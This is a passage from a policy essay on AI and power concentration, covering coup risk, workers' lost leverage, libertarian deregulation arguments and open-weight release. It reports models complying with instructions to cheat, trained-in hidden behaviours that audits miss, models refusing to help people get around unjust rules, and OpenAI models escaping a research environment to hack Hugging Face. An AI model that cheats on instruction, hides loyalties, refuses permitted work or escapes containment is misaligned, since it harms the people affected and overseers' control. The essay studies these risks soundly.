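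A determined chief executive might still remove the safeguards, and would have an excuse because some of them would slow the company's work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the safeguards to help anyway, because many people who would seize an easy opportunity would not spend years creating one. This is plausible, but it is a guess about people's character. Their expectation also depends on others noticing when safeguards are removed, and a company that adopted them voluntarily may have no duty to tell anyone.

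### What experiments have tested

Researchers have tested two parts of this argument: whether AI models carry out improper instructions, and whether auditors can find hidden behaviour. Claims about robot armies, secret factories and overwhelming strategic skill are based on reasoning about systems nobody has built yet.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and AI. Participants told a human or AI agent how to report die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would earn more by complying. The AI models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old,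 and cheating at dice is far less serious than treason. Still, the experiment supports the claim that replacing people with AI can remove refusals.

In another part of the study, about 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy when they delegated the task by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. Likewise, a leader who can give AI a broad goal may never have to give an explicit illegal order.

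Newer models refuse some attempts to gain power. Martorell and colleagues gave 24 models requests in which a user wanted to take power from someone else. The models refused 23.6 per cent of these on average, with refusals rising from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. Across all requests that would shift power, average refusal ranged from 1 per cent to 35 per cent depending on the model, so someone who wanted help could choose a different model.

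These figures do not measure how willing the models are to assist a coup. Each request was a single message that named no illegal method, and many ways of taking power from someone are legitimate, such as winning a rival's job. A model that refused all such requests could not help an opposition party compete for office. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and this may have changed the answers.

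One objection to the coup scenarios is that developers can train AI to obey the law. This would stop some plots, but plotters may control the courts or issue the decrees themselves, and then the model has to judge whether a rule is legitimate. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. A model like this might refuse to help a general stage a coup, but if the coup succeeded anyway, it might also refuse to help citizens defy the general's curfew.

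Refusals can also protect a government from its own people. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people, even for a peaceful demonstration in support of the government. So it matters who decides what a model refuses, as well as how reliably it refuses.

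Evidence on hidden loyalties is more limited. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into 56 models. The investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. This shows that an audit can miss a hidden behaviour. Nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive years of further development and a military's own tests.

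### How workers and taxpayers could lose leverage

Ordinary people could lose power without a coup, and without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exert deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, from the influence they have because large institutions cannot function without them. For more than a century, for example, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour. A state that depends on that labour has reasons to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, whatever its leaders think of them.

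If AI did most of the work, governments could raise most of their money from AI companies and from firms that use AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such governments to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A rentier state gains little revenue from building schools, so its rulers can neglect them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

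Drago and Laine's examples show that resource income does not determine how rulers behave. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a head in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by how threatened rulers feel, since those who fear an uprising share more of the money. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because automated police could also reduce that fear. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

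The argument therefore depends on whether voters can still influence the government when they have no economic leverage. The example of retired people is encouraging, because democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions even though they do little paid work. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire too, and the police and soldiers in those countries are human. No society has yet existed in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary.

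Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to build on each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Governments would adopt AI because their rivals did. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft and explain laws. In some versions of this future, power passes from all human groups to the AI systems themselves, which would be a different kind of disaster from a few people holding power.

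Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in such scenarios put up no meaningful opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that would slow it, such as social movements against AI and countries that adopt it at different speeds. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline is inevitable. But opposition is most effective while employers and governments still need people. Workers who can strike today could demand lasting protections, which would be much harder to win after they lost their jobs.

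### Slow institutions, physical limits and rivals

Institutions often take years to adopt new technology. Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, sceptical managers and trade unions among the things that could slow automation, and armies have good reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons. Forethought replies that military competition could rush armies into adopting these weapons, and that a coup needs only part of an army. Some coups have succeeded with only part of an army, but they did so because other soldiers did not intervene. A partly automated army would still contain people who could fight back, so the plotter's machines would have to defeat, deter or deceive them.

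Physical limits would hinder a secret military build-up more than other routes to power. Factories need materials, electricity and machinery, and for now they also need workers, who might reveal the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once produced at scale, but they add that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. These limits offer little protection against a leader who uses AI to surveil opponents and dismantle checks on power, because that would take very few robots.

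Rivals with their own AI could also make it harder for one group to seize power. If open-weight models and competing companies stay only months behind the leader, no company will easily gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking or strategy. Rivals could examine each other's models for hidden loyalties. They would do less to stop a president who already commands an automated army, unless their systems controlled part of the army or had to approve the orders given to it.

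80,000 Hours points out that people would be less willing to use AI to seize power if they thought it might turn on them. Better methods of making AI do what its operators want would remove this deterrent, so reducing the danger of AI turning on people could increase the danger of people using it to seize power.

Safeguards can also move the risk from one group to another. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A company's leaders would first have to build or take control of an armed force, while a head of state usually commands one already.

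## The libertarian and accelerationist case for minimal regulation

Many opponents of AI regulation would rather leave powerful AI with competing companies than give officials more control over it, because governments already command armies and police. Others want faster progress, or trust courts more than agencies. All of them want few rules for developers, but they disagree about subsidies, export controls and whether frontier AI should be an exception.

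### Liberty, progress and legal restraint

Libertarians think people should be free to build and use technology unless they harm others, whether or not the technology does much good. In *Freedom First*, Friedman (2026) argues that anyone who wants to restrict this freedom must show that the restriction is necessary, narrow and unlikely to concentrate power. He rejects requiring developers to get a licence before release. He adds that AI systems produce speech, so requiring official approval of their output could violate the First Amendment. Courts could still punish fraud or discrimination after release.

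*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) bases its accelerationist argument on the claims that growth produces nearly everything good and that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Andreessen is an investor whose firm backs AI companies.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon developed a more radical version, *effective accelerationism* or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues from thermodynamics that life and civilisation tend to get better at capturing and using energy, and that people should help this process along. The step from physics to ethics is weak, because a natural tendency can be bad for people. The manifesto also professes no special loyalty to biological life, while Andreessen insists that technology serves humanity.

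Conservatives who favour legal restraint are more concerned with how law changes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. He prefers to let judges apply old principles of contract, property and liability to new cases. He argues that agencies struggle to update detailed rules and that organised industries shape those rules to suit themselves.

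Five arguments recur across these camps.

| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good rules require knowledge that is scattered among many people and changes quickly. Officials cannot collect it in time. | Officials should respond to actual harms instead of setting rules in advance. |
| Delay | AI will save lives and create wealth. Rules postpone these benefits, and nobody counts the people who miss out. | The law should allow release by default. |
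| Competition | Customers can leave a bad company, and victims can sue it. Nobody can take their business away from a bad regulator. | Markets and courts should discipline AI companies. |
| State power | Governments have a monopoly of force, and AI removes practical limits on using it. Oversight gives officials a hold over AI. | Society should keep AI out of officials' control. |
| China | The country that leads in AI will gain great power. American rules slow only American companies. | The United States should not adopt them. |

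### What regulators can know

The argument from knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) observes that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which worker could do a different job. No central authority has all of this knowledge, but prices let people use it without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less without needing to know why.

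An AI regulator faces a similar difficulty, because officials cannot know every way a hospital or a small firm might use a model, or which errors each could tolerate. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, concludes that the law should generally let people experiment with new technology and deal with problems as they arise. Under this approach, anyone who wants to stop an experiment has to justify stopping it. The opposite approach, which he calls the precautionary principle, makes developers prove that an invention is harmless before they can use it.

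Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command scientific knowledge best, though someone would still have to choose the experts. Whether a model can break into a bank's software is much closer to a scientific question than whether a bank should use the model. Examiners can test for that ability without knowing every legitimate use of the model. So the knowledge problem is a strong objection to detailed rules on how businesses use AI, but a much weaker one to testing for a few dangerous capabilities. Prices also leave out harm to outsiders, such as the losses of a hospital that a customer attacks with the model.

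The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes a newer version of the argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. It points out that developers with full access to their models still cannot predict or eliminate false answers, so it is unclear how officials could certify a model as safe. That is a good reason to distrust certificates of safety, but an examiner can discover that a model is dangerous without being able to prove that a model is safe. And if developers cannot predict failures, their own judgement about when to release a model also deserves less trust.

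Thierer, too, accepts that precaution can make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites restrictions on uranium and bazookas. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) said that federal law should displace state rules on frontier AI, but that the standards agency NIST and its testing centre, CAISI, should oversee the safety of frontier models. One of his reasons was that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence available to federal ones, which implies that some regulators can know enough to be useful.

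Events in April 2026 made the danger harder to dismiss as hypothetical. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) notes that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's effort to fix the weaknesses Mythos had found, and that the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. Even AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* concluded that ideas such as evaluating models before release had "deserved refinement, not rejection". Still, Anthropic itself announced the danger and withheld the model, which fits Hayek's view that the people closest to a problem know most about it.

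Learning from experience also takes time. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that people often underestimate exponential growth until it is too late to respond well. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew about 25 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years. An official who waits for clear evidence of harm from a fast-growing technology may have very little time left to act.

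### Lives and wealth lost to delay

Officials can expect public blame for approving a dangerous product, but they rarely hear from the people a delayed useful product would have helped, because nobody knows who those people are. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. If a delay costs a developer $1 million in profit, it could therefore cost society $50 million. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, so it does not show how much good a particular AI model would do, or what harm it might cause to people who never used it.

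Fortune (2023) objected that Andreessen had left out the lives AI might end, and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The second point is less convincing, because the same general-purpose model can help both a medical researcher and a hacker, so holding it back delays both.

A proper comparison would count both the deaths a review causes through delay and the deaths it prevents. Suppose a model would save 120,000 lives a year and a review delays its release by a month. In that month, 10,000 people die whom the model would have saved. If the review also has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, it saves 10,000 lives on average, which offsets the loss. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. The example shows only that a short delay can lead to many deaths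 and still be worthwhile.

Even a month's delay matters commercially to AI companies. If prices fall at the rate Roodman and Bye found, a company that waits a month to release a model may face rivals that already offer the same ability for a fifth less.

### Nuclear power as a warning

Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as an example of regulation destroying a useful technology. Andreessen says the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, which was largely about air pollution. But American reactors did become far more expensive as safety rules multiplied.

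*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering and colleagues, 2016) compares costs in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. Some American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. American reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

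In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen calculated that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, apart from inflation. Construction time rose from about seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980, which roughly doubled the final cost, and extra labour and materials doubled it again. Builders sometimes had to redo work because the rules changed during construction. Cohen's estimate is best read as an upper limit, because he attributed practically all the extra time, labour and materials to regulation.

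*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of this. In recent projects, labour was up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. The study does not give a single figure for regulation's share of the increase, because new rules can also lead to more supervision and slower work.

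Lovering and colleagues also found that costs fell in South Korea, which regulated its reactors too but built similar ones repeatedly. This suggests that unstable rules and one-off designs raised costs in the United States more than the mere existence of a regulator did.

Building fewer reactors could still cause many deaths. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by displacing fossil fuels. More reactors would have prevented more deaths. This is good evidence that restrictions can cause deaths that nobody counts. But regulation tightened after Three Mile Island, so an industry that wants light rules has a strong interest in avoiding its first serious accident.

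### Competition and the limits of liability

Andreessen argues that a company in a free market must please its customers or lose them, while a monopoly or an agency does not have to. In an earlier essay on the website of his firm, a16z, he applied this to the fear that AI would enrich only its owners. The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone, he wrote, so companies will keep cutting prices until everyone can afford it. He added that hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that lawmakers can ban any harmful use of AI that turns out to be legal.

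A wide market makes it harder for one company to dictate terms, but buyers punish companies mainly for failures they notice and care about. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and added controls. A company can evidently restrain itself after an embarrassing incident, but Hugging Face would have been attacked even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI.

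Liability law is supposed to protect such outsiders. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who shares most of the libertarian objections to regulation, explains why it may fail in the worst cases. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and causes $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, so its owners could lose at most that much.

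Suppose the chance of this attack is 1 per cent. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the expected loss to Anthropic's owners is $8 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removes the danger would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the company. Competition weakens the company's incentive further if rivals skip the safeguard and save the $20 billion.

Compulsory insurance is one solution that relies less on officials. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would assess risks carefully because their own money would be at stake. This could work well for moderately large losses, but a loss of $5 trillion would probably bankrupt the insurers too.

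### The state as the most dangerous holder

Libertarians have another reason to prefer imperfect markets. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* argues that the greatest danger is a government made stronger by AI. Once AI makes it cheap to monitor millions of people, officials will face pressure to do so. The institute therefore distrusts safety as a reason for controlling AI infrastructure.

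This agrees with the research on coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in which a head of state needs less to seize power than a company does. But leaving AI companies alone would not stop a government from buying their products. If the state is the main danger, the argument supports strict limits on what officials may do with AI, which someone has to write and enforce.

The events of June 2026 supported the libertarians' suspicion. Executive Order 14409 let companies voluntarily submit unreleased frontier models to the government for up to 30 days of review, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that within weeks the administration had restricted Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at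 the government's request. He called this licensing in practice and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

But these events also weakened the belief that blocking AI legislation keeps the state out. The Civitas Institute says the president has no legal basis for a system to vet models before release, though it accepts that the public does not need immediate access to models with very strong hacking abilities. Officials exerted influence anyway, and a law defining their powers might have limited it.

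### Dean Ball's exception

Ball draws roughly that conclusion. He opposes new rules on biased algorithms, addictive products and misinformation, rejects pauses on AI development and is sceptical that AI itself will try to kill everyone. According to 80,000 Hours, he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It reports that his big concern about regulation is that society will lock itself into a bad arrangement.

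His exception covers catastrophes from the misuse of advanced AI, such as attacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He considers defending people from such attacks a basic reason for having a state, and thinks companies have too little incentive to prevent them. He also thinks the security agencies will inevitably notice powerful AI and try to monopolise it, so people who distrust the state should define its role before a crisis, while they can still influence the outcome.

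Ball wants private institutions to stand between the government and AI companies. SmarterX summarises his June 2026 proposal: independent auditors, certified by the government, would check each company against its own published safety framework. Officials would not approve individual models, so companies would not have to wait for them. But a company that writes its own framework can write one that is easy to meet, and LawAI objects to letting developers choose who judges them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that Ball has since joined OpenAI to work on frontier AI policy, so his employer has an interest in how AI companies are regulated.

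Some free-market writers think Ball concedes too much. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns that treating AI as a single thing, instead of a system with several layers, lets almost any risk justify sweeping oversight. Ball's exception is narrow only if the law specifies which capabilities and companies it covers.

### The race with China

In his a16z essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, because he expected the Communist Party to use AI to control people and to export its system. Sacks's warning about queues at a "DMV for AI" also reflects the rivalry with China.

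The damage from a review depends on what it delays. If a review delayed the release of every American model by 30 days, the American lead in public models would shrink by 30 days in total, not by another 30 days with each new model. During the review, the company could also use the model internally to develop the next one. The damage would grow if the review queue kept getting longer, as Sacks fears, or if lost sales left companies with less money for compute.

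Even a single 30-day loss would remove about a third of the lead that Raschka measured in early December 2026 over China's best open-weight model. The close competition that year strengthened the premise that the United States has little time to spare.

The premise that only Americans face rules is weaker. Kahn says China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These laws show that China regulates AI while trying to win the AI race, though not that it would hold back a dangerous frontier model. Kahn also says the United States could exempt models built specifically for national security, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea.

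The China argument can also favour more government control, because security officials will want to direct AI if it is decisive in a conflict between great powers. The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, asked whether China was frightening enough to justify handing AI to "the deep-state bureaucracy". A libertarian and a supporter of an arms race can oppose the same licensing bill but want very different things from the Pentagon.

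### Subsidies and export controls

Advocates of minimal regulation disagree about whether the government should support AI development. The Competitive Enterprise Institute opposes federal research programmes and industrial policy for AI because public money gives politicians influence over the technology. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wants companies to build aggressively without government interference, but he also wants government and industry to work together to manage risks and achieve Western dominance. Ball goes further in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, where he calls for the state to strengthen cyberdefence and make sure the country has enough data centres, chip factories and energy.

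Export controls on chips create a sharper conflict. Libertarians see them as a restriction on peaceful trade, while people whose main aim is to stay ahead of China see them as a way to slow it down. An e/acc supporter who wants intelligence to grow as fast as possible everywhere has little reason to support them.

Export controls on chips also weaken one of Andreessen's arguments. He says in the a16z essay that AI, unlike plutonium, is math and code, so stopping its spread would require totalitarian surveillance. But advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Just Security argues that controls on chips can gain time, and that governments could use the same bottleneck at home to license large training runs. People who think export controls work cannot easily claim that governing compute is impossible, though they can still object that it would give officials too much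 power.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose many restrictions on AI, but their premise is almost the opposite of the accelerationists'. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can invent a better method quickly, but companies must then turn it into useful products, and organisations must change how they work. Factory owners took decades to redesign their plants around electric motors. Fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology especially slowly.

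Narayanan and Kapoor compare two ways to deal with misuse: nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain capable models, and resilience, which makes society better able to withstand attacks, whoever has the models. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, cannot detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a few companies, so that a failure at one of them does more damage. They still support a role for government in disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

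The main weakness of this case is that attackers may adopt AI faster than institutions do. A hospital can take months to replace vulnerable software, while a criminal who gets a better model can use it the same day. Slow adoption makes sudden economic upheaval less likely, but it also delays defences against attacks.

Anthropic combined the two approaches with Mythos, withholding the model from the public while selected companies used it to find and fix weaknesses. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such restrictions can concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money away from upgrading vulnerable systems. The restrictions also give defenders only a temporary advantage. If open-weight models lag by as much as AISI estimated, anyone could download similar abilities within a few months.

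## Open release of model weights as a check on power

Supporters of open release want powerful AI to be so widely held that nobody can take it away. A company that sells access to a model can cut customers off, and a government can order it to do so, but neither can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The US government's June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 applied even to foreigners who worked at Anthropic. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Anthropic responded by disabling the model for every user. If the weights had been public, people could have kept running the model on their own machines.

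Public weights also let rivals build on a finished model without paying to train one, and let users examine and adapt it. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or control. Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected, but people who run their own copy of a model don't have to rely on the developer to do so. They may still struggle to understand the model, because its weights are billions of numbers and even auditors can miss hidden behaviour.

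A developer can also stop releasing new models. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software thrives on contributed labour, while open models need a great deal of money. Volunteers who could maintain an abandoned program can't easily train the successor to an abandoned frontier model.

### Zuckerberg, LeCun and Buterin

Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, argues that wide access to AI creates a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects the same in cybersecurity, where one person with superhuman skills could break into almost anything, but widespread access to those skills would help everyone secure their systems. He thinks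 the most dangerous course would be for AI companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks. Equally good lawyers offset each other because a judge hears both sides under the same rules, but a hacker can choose what to attack and when, and needs only one weakness.

Zuckerberg accepts more government involvement than the essay's title suggests. He proposes that:

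- AI companies give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and engineers to help secure critical systems;
- AI companies help the police identify people who try to misuse models;
- the government restrict the production and distribution of dangerous biological and chemical materials;
- the United States keep its export controls on chips.

He opposes a fixed review period before release and restrictions on foreign open models. Officials would get powerful models before the public did, and he proposes no specific limits on what they could do with them. He does promise a private mode for Meta's AI agents that even Meta could not read.

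Much of Zuckerberg's essay is about agents that Meta would run for its users. People who wanted more compute would bid for it in an auction. Meta would release the weights of only some models. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

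Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who left Meta and started his own company, is more worried about culture and information. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies make these assistants, their biases will influence what everyone learns. LeCun wants many different assistants for the same reason a society needs many newspapers.

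Few countries can afford to train a leading model alone, so LeCun and his colleagues started Project Tapestry. Its participants train a shared model on their own computers and exchange the model's parameters, so nobody has to hand over their data. Each country could then adapt the shared model to its own language and values.

LeCun thinks the dangers of open models are greatly exaggerated and compares restrictions on AI to restrictions on the printing press. He says that current language models are "not very smart" except in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check their answers. But hacking depends largely on understanding code, and a hacker can check whether an attack worked, so LeCun's exception covers one of the main dangers his opponents worry about.

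For Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the case for wide access depends on how easy it is to defend against attacks. He calls his position d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues in *d/acc* (2025) that decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, spreading powerful tools can lead to a catastrophe, or to a permanent ruler who offers protection from one. He therefore wants people to speed up defensive technology, such as air filters, early detection of viruses and secure software.

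He would also accept holding AI's users and developers legally liable, and perhaps the owners of computers that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless international bodies signed an approval every week. These bodies would have enormous power, but they could not use it to favour one company or country, because each approval would cover all the chips or none.

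### Who can run a public model

Amodei objects that giving away a model does not give away the chips to run it. Suppose one copy of a model needs ten chips. A company with a million chips can run 100,000 copies, while a hospital with 20 chips can run two. Their AI is equally capable, but the company can do 50,000 times as much with it. Amodei says the owners of the most compute are roughly the frontier AI companies and perhaps the hardware suppliers.

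The difference may not matter much to the hospital, since two copies may be all it needs and it can rent more chips from a cloud provider. If that provider raises its prices, the hospital can take the same model elsewhere. So open release protects ordinary customers fairly well, but it does much less to limit uses of AI that benefit from huge numbers of copies, such as automated research or the surveillance of a whole population.

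LeCun expects AI to follow the history of the internet, where cheap hardware and open-source software replaced expensive proprietary systems. But Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, whereas AI is moving into ever larger data centres. Falling prices help people run models that were once the best, without giving everyone an equal share of current compute.

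Zuckerberg relies on the same inequality in compute when he argues that open models are safe. He expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute to run the same models. But this advantage would also keep the police and the military ahead of ordinary citizens, including those trying to resist an abusive government.

He also concedes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough compute to compete, while devoting most of it to people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on how a few companies chose to use their data centres.

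### Chinese models in American companies

American businesses already use open-weight models on a large scale, many of them Chinese. In a joint report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that this could make the United States dependent on China. They said businesses were adopting these models for their price, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model was a competitive alternative.

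Airbnb told the committees that it used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees chose their examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such use is either.

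The chairs compared the trend to the spread of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

A Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that runs on an American server, and the committees accepted that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will go to China. But Chinese models may still behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. Companies that have built products around them may also need the next version, which the developer could decide to sell rather than release openly. The chairs said China had already begun to make money from this dependence.

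They also said that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, open models partly depend on the closed models they compete with, and could fall further behind if American companies found a way to prevent this distillation.

The report recommends building an American alternative. It also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In July, amid reports that officials were considering a ban on businesses using Chinese open-weight models, Amodei argued in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that such a ban would do nothing to stop misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would, however, protect American AI companies from cheap competitors.

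### Why one release is enough

A developer that delays releasing a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. Buterin describes the further training that removes safeguards from public weights as a "speed-bump".

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose ten developers have equally powerful models, and releasing one would do more harm than good. Each developer considers the question in good faith, but has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. The paper recommends that people in this position give weight to what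 the rest of the group thinks, even when they disagree.

If each of N people who hold a model has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Holders | Chance of disaster if p is 1 per cent | Chance of disaster if p is 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% |

These probabilities are invented. Real holders differ greatly, and most would never try to cause a disaster. Their chances of success are also linked, because the same obstacle, such as a shortage of a particular material, could stop all of them.

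The unilateralist's curse can also make a regulator too cautious. If any one of ten officials could block a beneficial release, and each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, they would block it 65 per cent of the time.

### When many defenders help

If 500 holders have access instead of five, the risk stays at about 5 per cent only if wide access makes each holder a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster. This is most plausible for software, because one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the fix. Zuckerberg's example is Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's models hacked, which he says relied on open models to patch weaknesses after a security incident.

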